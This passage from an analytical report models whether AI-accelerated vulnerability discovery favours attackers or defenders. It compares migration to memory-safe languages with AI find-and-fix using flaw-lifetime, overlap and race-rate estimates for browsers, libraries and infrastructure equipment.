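| High | 81%, all C and C++ CVEs on Anthropic's list | Almost 100% | 81% |

Memory-safe code would therefore probably remove 50% to 80% of the danger, with about 70% as the best single estimate. These figures depend on engineers keeping unsafe Rust to a few percent of the code and not introducing new security flaws in the rewrite. If AI continues to improve at finding logic bugs, the share will fall towards 50%.

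## Could AI clear old C code of flaws without a rewrite?

Rewriting C and C++ in Rust is slow, and it would leave perhaps 30% of the danger in place. The alternative is to keep the old code and use AI to find and fix its flaws. This works on logic bugs as well as memory errors, and nobody has to show that a new program behaves like the old one. But it can clear the code only if searchers find flaws faster than developers add them and eventually run out of old ones to find. So far, stronger models have kept finding more. In 2026, a search of Firefox with a newer model found twelve times as many flaws as a search with an older model earlier that year.

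### How old code gets cleaner

Google's argument for leaving old code alone, introduced earlier, is that vulnerability density falls exponentially as code ages. This happens if searchers remove the same fraction of the remaining flaws every year:

density after t years = initial density × e^(−t/L)

Here *L* is the mean vulnerability lifetime. Google's value of 2.5 years, based on Android and Chromium, makes five-year-old code e², or 7.4, times cleaner than new code. Its lower ratio of 3.4 is based on a 2022 academic study and implies a longer lifetime:

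L = 5 ÷ ln 3.4 ≈ 4.1 years

The choice of lifetime matters more as the code gets older:

| Age of code | Flaws remaining if L = 2.5 years | Flaws remaining if L = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 30% |
| 10 years | 2% | 9% |
| 20 years | 0.03% | 0.8% |

Google used the 2.5-year lifetime to simulate a project that starts out mostly in memory-unsafe languages. The code doubles in size every six years. Developers take ten years to switch their new code to memory-safe languages, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They change old code only to fix bugs. By the final year the project has more unsafe code than at the start, yet far fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities, because most of the unsafe code is old. Google says Android has done even better than the simulation.

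The simulated project improves because its developers fix old flaws and add fewer new ones. A project that kept writing C would benefit only from fixing old flaws.

### 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects

The ratio of 3.4 comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects that consist mainly of C or C++, including Linux, Firefox, Chromium, OpenSSL and FFmpeg. Each project's change history gave the date of the fix. The date when the flaw entered the code was harder to establish, so they estimated it in three steps:

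1. They took the lines that the fix removed and the lines next to any code it added.
2. They used `git blame` to look up when someone had last changed each of those lines.
3. They averaged the dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines.

For 1,171 of the CVEs, developers or other researchers had already identified the change that caused the flaw. The method overestimated the lifetimes of these flaws by 117 days on average. Individual estimates could be wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out in a large sample.

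The flaws' mean lifetime was 1,501 days (4.1 years), and an exponential curve fitted 98% of the data well. RAND, a US research organisation, found averages of about three years for flaws in IT infrastructure software.

The average flaw lifetime was shortest in Chromium, at 2.1 years, compared with 7.1 years in OpenSSL and 8.7 in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. At OpenSSL's average, five-year-old code would be only twice as clean as new code. Google's figure of 7.4 times therefore applies to projects that find and fix flaws unusually fast, and few makers of infrastructure software can match that speed.

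Lifetimes also grew by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were clearing a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones. If developers had been clearing a backlog, young flaws should have become rarer among those fixed, but the curve kept its shape. But in some projects, including Chromium, the average age of the code rose faster than the age of the flaws, which suggests that some old parts had few findable flaws left.

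### What the measured lifetimes leave out

Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after somebody finds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program starts with 100 flaws. Searchers can find 60 of them, with a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, and the other 40 are too subtle for anyone's tools. After ten years, 41 flaws would remain, including the 40 subtle ones. Researchers who studied the fixed flaws would measure a lifetime of about 2.5 years and predict that only two of the 100 remained.

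Growth can also make lifetimes look too short. A growing project has more young code than old, so searchers find more young flaws even if old ones are just as easy to find. If Google's 2.5 years is a plain average of fixed flaws in a code base that doubles every six years, the corrected lifetime is:

1/L = 1/2.5 − (ln 2)/6 ≈ 0.284, so L ≈ 3.5 years

Five-year-old code would then be about four times cleaner than new code, not 7.4 times.

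Alexopoulos and colleagues considered the objection that old code might seem clean because nobody searches it. They doubted that people searched old and very old code very differently, but suggested repeating the measurements some years later. AI searches have since provided a rough test. If the mean lifetime is 4.1 years, about one flaw in 700 should survive for 27 years, as one did in OpenBSD until Mythos Preview found it. One such flaw does not refute the formula, since an operating system can have hundreds of flaws over its history. But the same model found bugs in Firefox that were 15 and 20 years old, and a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* says such flaws survived because the expertise needed to find them is rare and expensive. If that is right, much of the apparent decay reflected the limits of what human experts could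 search.

Earlier improvements in bug-finding tools did not clear old code of flaws. Modern fuzzers came into wide use in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to uncover many old memory flaws in Linux at first, raising the average lifetime of the flaws found, and then to catch new flaws early, lowering it. They saw neither effect. One possible reason is that the fuzzers kept improving. In the kernel's code for USB devices, a researcher reported one batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzer later found more.

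### Do flaws run out?

Security researchers were arguing about this long before AI could search code. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a public database of vulnerabilities from May 2003 to look for signs that software improves as people fix it. He followed four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear fall in the rate at which flaws were discovered. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in a product, he found a significant decline in that rate for only one of the four years he tested, 1999.

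Pooling all the data gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but Rescorla thought this was too optimistic because the data included young programs, which cannot contain old flaws and so make old flaws look rarer. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, fixing one does little good, because an attacker would probably have found a different one. Announcing the fix can do harm by revealing the flaw to attackers. Rescorla suggested putting less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from attacks and installing patches faster.

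Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*. They studied OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first, and traced each flaw through the source code's history because the database didn't reliably show when flaws began. Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 62% of which were already in the first version studied. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that about two thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end of the period.

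*Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

A falling number of reports may also mean that people are searching less. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they could not measure how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were. Clark, Frei and colleagues studied a decade of vulnerabilities in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) and concluded that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does. Neuhaus and Plattner found in *Software Security Economics* (2012) that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell with the number of fixes. This is consistent with the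 number of fixes depending on how many people work on security, but a rise in reports could also bring in more people to fix the flaws.

The AI discoveries suggest that both sides could be partly right, because searchers can use up the flaws their methods reveal and a better method can then reveal more. OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw dates from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, but nobody reported it during that study or for two decades afterwards. By Shi and colleagues' measure, Firefox had been getting safer until 2020, yet Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone.

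### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

The value of fixing a flaw depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have found it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated how often this happens, using a private collection of zero-day exploits. The collection came from an anonymous research group and covered 2002 to 2016, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. More than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public.

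Ablon's slides, in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, give an average life expectancy of 6.9 years and a 5.7% chance per year that someone else finds the same flaw. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the period examined. If the yearly chance stays constant, the chance over 6.9 years is:

1 − 0.943^6.9 ≈ 33%

AI seems to have made such overlaps more common. In a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), wtarreau, a member of the Linux kernel's security list, said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day it also received reports of the same bug from different people, which wtarreau said had never happened before.

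When attackers and defenders find more of the same flaws, find-and-fix is more useful than Rescorla's argument implies, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. Slow fixes also become more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to find the flaw before it is fixed.

Overlap can also help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose, in an invented example, that two teams search the same program separately. Team A finds 60 flaws and Team B finds 50, of which 15 are the same. Team B has therefore found a quarter of Team A's flaws. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, the total must be about four times 50, or 200. In general:

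N ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

Here *n1* and *n2* are the numbers of flaws each team found, *m* is the number both found, and *N* is the estimated total. Together the teams found 95 different flaws, so about 105 remain.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the program had another 300 flaws too subtle for either team, the estimate would still be 200. Two similar AI models could easily miss the same flaws. If the teams search different parts of the program, their findings will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

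### Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

VulnCheck counts 1,654 findings that Anthropic has marked as duplicates, although a table in the same article gives 1,670. Suppose that every duplicate is a flaw that someone else had also found. The share of Anthropic's findings that are duplicates would then estimate the share of all findable flaws that other people know about. But the answer depends on which of Anthropic's totals goes in the denominator:

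| Denominator | Findings | Share that are duplicates | Estimated total, compared with what others have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidate findings | 37,966 | 4.4% | 23 times as many |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 | 22.5% | 4.4 times |
| Findings that security firms confirmed | 6,009 | 27.5% | 3.6 times |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 32.5% | 3.1 times |

The first share is too low because nobody has reviewed most of the candidates, so many duplicates among them would be unmarked. The last share is probably too high because Anthropic has removed many duplicates from its count of reports. The ledger is the best total to divide by, since the duplicates are entries in it.

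Even the 22.5% does not reliably measure overlap with other searchers, because some of the entries duplicate Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates also jumped from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending, but a batch update of the records seems more likely to explain most of such a sudden rise.

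Some of the overlap is real, though. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* points to several patches that seem to predate Anthropic's reports. In another case, the security company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

A simpler comparison comes from OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, which found 948 flaws. People were already discussing about a third of them publicly. If the public had found the same share of all flaws of that kind, the total would be about three times the number publicly known. Like the invented example, this estimate leaves out flaws too subtle for either OpenAI's model or the public to find.

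### Firefox under two models

Scanning the same program with successive models shows more directly whether its flaws are running out. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's account, in which Opus 4.6 found 22 security bugs in Firefox and the later Mythos Preview found 271.

The better model probably does not explain all of the twelvefold increase, because Ben Asher and colleagues spent only two weeks on the first search and Mozilla's later effort was much larger. But if the first search had found nearly all of Firefox's flaws, even a larger effort would have found few more.

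Anthropic's test on 21 known logic bugs, described in the previous section, more clearly separates the effect of the model from the effect of the effort. If developers had fixed the five bugs that Opus 4.5 found, 16 would have remained, and newer models could find many of those.

Two scans of Firefox are too few to show a long-term trend. A better experiment would run the same model again after developers had fixed the flaws it first found, and then run a stronger model. If the repeat scan found almost nothing but the stronger model found hundreds of flaws, the developers would have fixed only the flaws the first model could find. If the stronger model also found very little, the code would probably be getting clean.

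Curl may be closer to that second result. Three weeks after the October 2026 release that fixed 22 flaws, Anthropic's scanner found only five more vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The team's higher threshold for calling something a vulnerability explains part of the drop. Curl is also a small program that people search unusually closely for flaws.

### Finding every flaw or preventing new ones

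Mozilla believes that defenders can win by searching for flaws. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, which gives some support to Holley's view. If AI were uncovering new kinds of flaw that people cannot recognize, there would be less reason to expect the flaws to run out.

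The number of flaws can be very large even if it is finite, and developers keep adding to it. Google argued in 2024 that searching for flaws treats the symptoms of memory-unsafe code and leaves the cause in place. Fuzzing requires constant pressure on teams to run the tools, check the results and fix the flaws, and even heavily fuzzed code still has vulnerabilities. Google proposes to "turn off the tap" by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and then let the number of old flaws fall over time.

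The decay formula shows how AI search and memory-safe languages together affect the number of flaws. If developers add flaws at a steady rate, the number in the code eventually settles at the number added per year times their mean lifetime in years. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year, AI search cuts the mean lifetime from 4.1 years to six months, and memory-safe languages prevent 70% of new flaws. The 100 and the six months are invented, and the 70% comes from the estimate in the previous section.

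| | Lifetime of 4.1 years | Lifetime of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new flaws a year | 410 flaws in the code | 50 |
| 30 new flaws a year | 123 | 15 |

In this example, faster searching helps more than safer languages, and using both helps most. But the result depends on AI being able to find every flaw. Any it can't find will stay in the code and build up year after year. A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that the code has no flaws, whereas Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors even when nobody knows how to find them.

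Attackers also need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Rescorla traces this argument to work by Anderson on software reliability. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. After defenders fix 90%, 100 remain, and the attacker's chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After defenders fix 99% of the flaws, ten remain and the chance falls to about 10%. Most of the benefit therefore comes near the end of the search, when the remaining flaws are hardest to find.

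AI can also search new code for flaws before it goes into a product, which makes finding and fixing them more like prevention. Commenters on LWN suggested having models check each change before developers accept it, or running them for a few hours before each release. One commenter said Andrew Morton was trying to require changes to the Linux kernel's memory-management code to go through an automated review tool called Sashiko. Such checks would stop many flaws from reaching users, but a stronger model might still find the ones they missed.

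If each new generation of models finds more flaws, defenders will have to keep paying for new searches. OpenAI's search of Linux cost about 40 cents a line, including exploits and patches. At that price, one search of the 140 million lines in the middle estimate would cost $56 million. Ten searches would cost $560 million, four times the cost of translating the same code at IFP's price of a dollar a line. Later searches would probably be cheaper, since computing costs tend to fall and fewer flaws would need patches.

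Neither price covers all the work maintainers would have to do. They already receive reports much faster than they can fix flaws, so faster searches alone would mostly add to the backlog of reports.

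## Does any plausible migration schedule close the exposure window?

Migration probably can't close the exposure window for the C and C++ already in use. If AI made attackers ten times faster while defenders kept fixing flaws at the same pace, restoring the earlier odds through migration alone would require engineers to replace old code, and machines to be running the new version, within about three months on average. None of the plans described so far gets new code onto machines that quickly. Migration can still protect some software, especially if engineers start with the code that attackers can reach most easily.

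### Three rates for one flaw

Take a single memory-safety flaw in C code that is running today. An attacker may find it, at yearly rate *a*. Defenders may remove it with a deployed fix, at rate *r*. Or engineers may replace the code that contains it and get the replacement onto running systems, at rate *m*. A rate of 0.1 means that the event would take ten years on average if nothing else came first. If the rates stay constant and don't affect one another, the chance that the attacker comes first is:

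a ÷ (a + r + m)

The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Case | a | r | m | Attacker comes first | Average time until one of the three happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 18% | 22 months |
| AI speeds up attackers and fixes tenfold | 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 20% | 2.4 months |
| AI speeds up only attackers | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 69% | 8 months |
| The same, with much faster migration | 1 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 18% | 2.2 months |

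If both sides speed up equally, the odds hardly change, though everything happens sooner. If only attackers speed up, *r* and *m* must total 4.5 to restore the 18%. With *r* still at 0.4, *m* must be 4.1, which means an average wait of three months for replacement. Faster fixes would work just as well in the formula.

Nobody has measured *a* directly. RAND's pre-AI estimate was a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would find a given zero-day. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that two or more people had independently discovered 12.7% of the vulnerabilities in their data, with shares ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These shares make 0.1 a reasonable starting point for *a*, although they are not yearly rates.

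A tenfold increase is also plausible. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose more than tenfold in about two years, according to a list member quoted by Willison (2026), and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The people sending those reports want the flaws fixed, so the increase is only indirect evidence about attackers.

Anthropic's figures give a rough check on *r*. Between May and November 2026, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, while an average of about 2,980 were waiting:

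532 patches ÷ 0.45 years ÷ 2,980 waiting flaws ≈ 0.4 a year

That rate covers only the time until the upstream patch. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) estimates that after 100 days only about half of machines have patches for half of vulnerabilities. Adding a delay of that size lowers *r* to about 0.34. *r* is lower still for flaws that no defender has found yet, but it can be far higher for critical flaws in well-staffed projects.

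Firefox resembles the case where both sides speed up, because Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in a typical month of 2025. The volunteers falling behind on Anthropic's reports are closer to the 69% case.

### How long each schedule would take

For a given schedule, *m* is one divided by the average time, in years, before a line of old code is replaced. If a project replaces the same number of lines every year, that average is half the length of the project. At 20 million lines a year, for example, replacing 140 million lines takes seven years, so the average is 3.5 years and *m* is 0.29.

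The table uses the low, middle and high estimates of how much code needs to move, and these assumptions:

- Under "new code only", engineers leave the old code alone, as in Google's simulation.
- Android's recent pace is 1.7 million lines a year. Most of that was new code, but here all of it replaces old code.
- The Great Refactor translates 100 million lines in five years, and continues at the same pace if there is more to do.
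- A team of 21 engineers working at the pace that Galen Hunt proposed at Microsoft would translate 252 million lines a year.
- With instant translation, the only delay is installation. Every machine still running the old code has the same chance of an update each month.

Each cell gives the time to replace 90% of the code, with *m* in brackets.

| Schedule | Low: 10 million lines | Middle: 140 million | High: 2 billion |
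|---|---|---|---|
| New code only | Never (0) | Never (0) | Never (0) |
| Android's recent pace | 5.3 years (0.34) | 74 years (0.02) | 1,060 years (0.002) |
| The Great Refactor | 5 months (4.0) | 6.3 years (0.29) | 90 years (0.02) |
| 21 engineers at Hunt's target | 13 days (50) | 6 months (3.6) | 7 years (0.25) |
| Instant translation, installed after 2 years on average | 4.6 years (0.5) | 4.6 years (0.5) | 4.6 years (0.5) |
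| Instant translation, installed after 10 years on average | 23 years (0.1) | 23 years (0.1) | 23 years (0.1) |

Only Hunt's target applied to the low estimate clearly exceeds the required 4.1. The Great Refactor comes close on the low estimate, as does Hunt's target on the middle estimate. But those rows count only the time until the new code is ready, not the time it takes to install it. If installation takes two years on average, no translation speed can raise *m* above 0.5, and even at 0.5 the attacker comes first 53% of the time.

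The fast schedules are also untested at this scale. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI to move part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The developer produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks with hundreds of small prompts, and the new version's output matched the old one's exactly. At that pace, 21 developers would write roughly 14 million lines a year and take ten years to cover the middle estimate.

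A team may not keep up its pace from one project to the next. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that each codebase has its own idioms, build system and hidden rules, so a method that works on one rarely transfers to another. AI agents may adapt better than older tools, but the Great Refactor would need them to do so across hundreds of libraries.

Developers are also still adding unsafe code. The Linux kernel alone gains about 1.7 million lines of it a year, which would cancel out the entire effort if migration proceeded at Android's pace. Writing new code in Rust would stop that growth but leave the flaws in the old code.

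### Replacing the most exposed code first

The table treats every line as equally dangerous, but a small part of the code handles most of the data from untrusted sources. Suppose the 10 million lines in the low estimate contain half (an invented figure) of the exploitable memory-safety flaws in the middle estimate's 140 million lines. Migrating those 10 million lines first would then remove half of the flaws after rewriting about 7% of the code.

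At 20 million lines a year, the Great Refactor would finish the exposed code in six months and start on the rest. After one year:

Exposed code first: 50% + (10 ÷ 130) × 50% ≈ 54% of the flaws removed

Random order: 20 ÷ 140 ≈ 14% of the flaws removed

Replacing the code in random order would take almost four years to remove as many flaws. Replacing the exposed code first also makes slower schedules worthwhile. A team working at Android's pace would need 82 years to replace all 140 million lines, but only about six years to replace the exposed part.

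Attackers also search exposed code first, so *a* is probably higher there than elsewhere. That makes replacing each line more valuable but leaves less time to do it. The new versions still have to reach users, so translating an image library in a month does little for a hospital that will run the old copy for another five years.

### Flaws that remain after a rewrite

So far, the formula has covered only memory errors that Rust would prevent. The earlier section's middle estimate was that a rewrite removes 68% of flaws. For the other 32%, *m* is effectively zero.

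This limits what migration can achieve even at infinite speed. Suppose only attackers speed up and engineers replace all the C and C++ overnight. The chance that an attacker comes first, averaged over all flaws, is then:

32% × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4) ≈ 23%

That is still above the original 18%. Getting back to 18% would also require faster fixes, which is a reason to spend on improving *r* even where migration is going well.

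### Who gets the tools first?

The rates will also change over time. The next table keeps *m* at 0.05 and applies the same tenfold increases, but starts them at different times.

| What happens | Attacker comes first |
|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders speed up together | 20% |
| Defenders speed up six months after attackers | 45% |
| Defenders speed up two years after attackers | 66% |
| Defenders speed up six months before attackers | 5% |
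| Attackers speed up after six months, and defenders never do | 57% |

If defenders take two years to catch up, they do little better than if they had never tried, because attackers have found most of the flaws by then. A six-month head start helps a lot if defenders use it to deploy fixes ten times faster, but if they use it only to collect more reports, the chance that an attacker comes first still rises to 57%.

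Defenders cannot count on much more time than that. In a November 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues report that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached expert level at finding and confirming flaws within months of the commercial systems.

An attacker who cannot get the best model can partly make up for it by running cheap ones many times. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether inexpensive models can find flaws that AI has found before. Four scans with the same model found 12 to 20 more CVEs than one scan, and spreading the scans across different models found still more because the models missed different flaws. The benchmark gave the models the vulnerable files, so finding the flaws in a whole project would be harder.

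### What the formula leaves out

An 18% chance for one flaw does not mean an 18% chance of an attack. If a product contains ten such flaws and the outcomes are independent, the chance that attackers find at least one before defenders remove it is:

1 − 0.82^10 ≈ 86%

The outcomes are not fully independent. A programmer may have made the same mistake in ten places, so whoever finds one can quickly find the others. The same code can also be used in thousands of products, as Brotli's decoder is. One flaw in such code may matter more than a thousand in programs that few people use, and an average over all flaws hides this difference.

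The rates are not constant either. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came in the first month after the original disclosure. A published patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. So *a* may jump when the fix appears, before many machines have installed it. The formula also slightly understates the risk of slow migrations. It gives a 59% chance that the attacker comes first during the seven-year Great Refactor, but calculating year by year from the schedule gives 64%.

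Attackers also choose which flaws to use. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, notes that CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, when about 4,000 published flaws were rated critical. Chauvin thinks lack of time was the main reason attackers didn't exploit more. If so, AI could increase attacks considerably by saving attackers time, even if it found no new flaws.

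Making flaws cheaper to find may not increase attacks in proportion, nor may removing flaws reduce them in proportion, because attackers have other ways in. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that attackers use whatever route is cheapest, including stolen passwords and phishing. It cites Verizon's finding that attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 22%.

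### How other models compare

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat flaws as a queue. New flaws keep arriving, and each leaves when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. Their inputs are illustrative as well:

| | Flaws arriving per unit of time | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Fourfold speed-up on both sides | 20 | 8.24 | 41% |
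| Fourfold speed-up for attackers only | 20 | 13.23 | 66% |

As in the three-rate formula, the shares stay level when both sides speed up and rise sharply when only attackers do. But Yun and colleagues emphasize the number of attacks, which quadruples even when the share stays the same. That is because they also assume that flaws arrive four times as fast. If AI only made it quicker to find a fixed stock of old flaws, attackers would exploit about as many as before, but sooner.

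Yun and colleagues also fitted their model to 4,410 flaws that Google's fuzzing service had found in open-source C and C++ projects. Very long patching times were much more common than a constant rate would predict, so a single value of *r* understates how many flaws stay open for years.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same race formula for the chance that defenders discover a flaw before an attacker does. After that, each attacker using a flaw attracts others. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them, after allowing for new arrivals.

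In one example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20, and attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

The number of exploits can't be infinite, since there are only so many machines to attack. The result also depends on Cosandal and colleagues' choice to double the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which attackers finish and leave. If both doubled, the growth rate would be 0.30 and the expected number of exploits would stay finite. A more reliable conclusion is that the slower of discovery and patching limits the defense, so improving the faster one achieves little.

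Lohn and Jackson conclude from their model that installing patches faster helps defenders much more than writing them faster, because about 80% of vulnerabilities already had a patch when they became public. Installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%. They say it would also cut the number of exposed computers after 100 days by "400 percent", which presumably means a four- or fivefold reduction.

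Lohn and Jackson are more doubtful about the benefits of better searching. A tool that finds a limited set of flaws faster helps defenders finish sooner, perhaps before release. A tool that never stops finding new flaws may do more harm than good, because it keeps giving attackers more to use and defenders more to fix. In 2022, they found that fuzzers behaved like the first kind of tool and groups of people like the second. AI that reads code as people do could also behave like the second.

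*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) considers attacks spreading through an organization with 260 connected systems while AI finds flaws eight times faster than before. Doubling repair capacity leaves a risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, which makes it harder for an attack to spread between systems, leaves 0.83, and doing both leaves 0.62. According to the abstract, segmentation can work better than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs, but in this network, which has such hubs, faster repair works better.

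Forecasts without equations often predict that attackers will gain first and defenders later. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts this, as does Chauvin, who expects a rough 2026 and 2027 because patches spread slowly and many devices rarely or never get updates. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods have found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined, so no later model would find as many there. If this is right, *a* will fall once the fixes are running. But successive Claude models have improved on known logic bugs, which is a reason to doubt Chauvin's estimate.

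Wider reviews do not settle whether AI favors attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that the advantage varies from tool to tool and depends partly on decisions about research and deployment. Who has to install the fix matters at least as much.

### Platforms, libraries and equipment

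The next table applies the three rates to different kinds of software, assuming that attackers are already ten times faster and that rewriting in Rust removes 68% of flaws. All the inputs are guesses.

| Software | a | r | m | Attacker first, without migration | Attacker first, with migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrally updated platforms | 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 18% |
| Widely used open-source libraries | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 71% | 59% |
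| Long-lived infrastructure equipment | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 91% | 86% |

**Centrally updated platforms.** Companies that make browsers, phones and cloud services can keep up, mainly by deploying fixes quickly. When *r* is already 4, migration adds little to the odds for an existing flaw. It is more useful for preventing new flaws and replacing exposed parts, as Chromium did with its image and font readers. Phones that no longer receive updates belong with the equipment below.

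**Widely used open-source libraries.** Migration could make a real difference to small, exposed libraries with good tests, but it cannot protect the whole group in time. The table assumes that even if translation were instant, products would take two years on average to adopt the new version. Faster releases and funding for maintainers would help more than migration. If these raised *r* from 0.4 to 2, the chance that an attacker comes first would fall from 59% to 30%. Quicker adoption would help with both patches and rewritten libraries, because they reach products by the same route.

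No schedule in the table closes the window for long-lived infrastructure equipment that is already installed. With a ten-year average delay, replacing 90% of it takes 23 years, however fast AI translates the code. Okhravi and colleagues list certification among the reasons that wholesale rewrites have been largely impractical. Buyers can ask for memory-safe code in the next generation of equipment, but that will mostly protect systems in the late 2030s and after.

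Operators of this equipment have historically had some protection because skilled attackers were scarce and went after more valuable targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that replacing skilled human labor with AI could produce far more attacks. A small water utility that nobody had time to attack in 2024 may now be worth attacking with an AI agent.

Operators can still reduce *a* by making the equipment harder to reach. Disconnecting a controller from the internet stops most people from exploiting a flaw in its code, even if they can still find it. If isolation cut *a* tenfold, the chance that an attacker comes first would fall from 86% to 39%. Faghani's weak result for segmentation suggests that partial barriers inside an organization may achieve much less.

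Agarwal likewise says that a hospital that bought its imaging system can realistically only contain a flaw in it and press the supplier for a fix. He recommends giving every such flaw a named owner and a decision date, because an operator who is "waiting on vendor" has not yet decided what to do.
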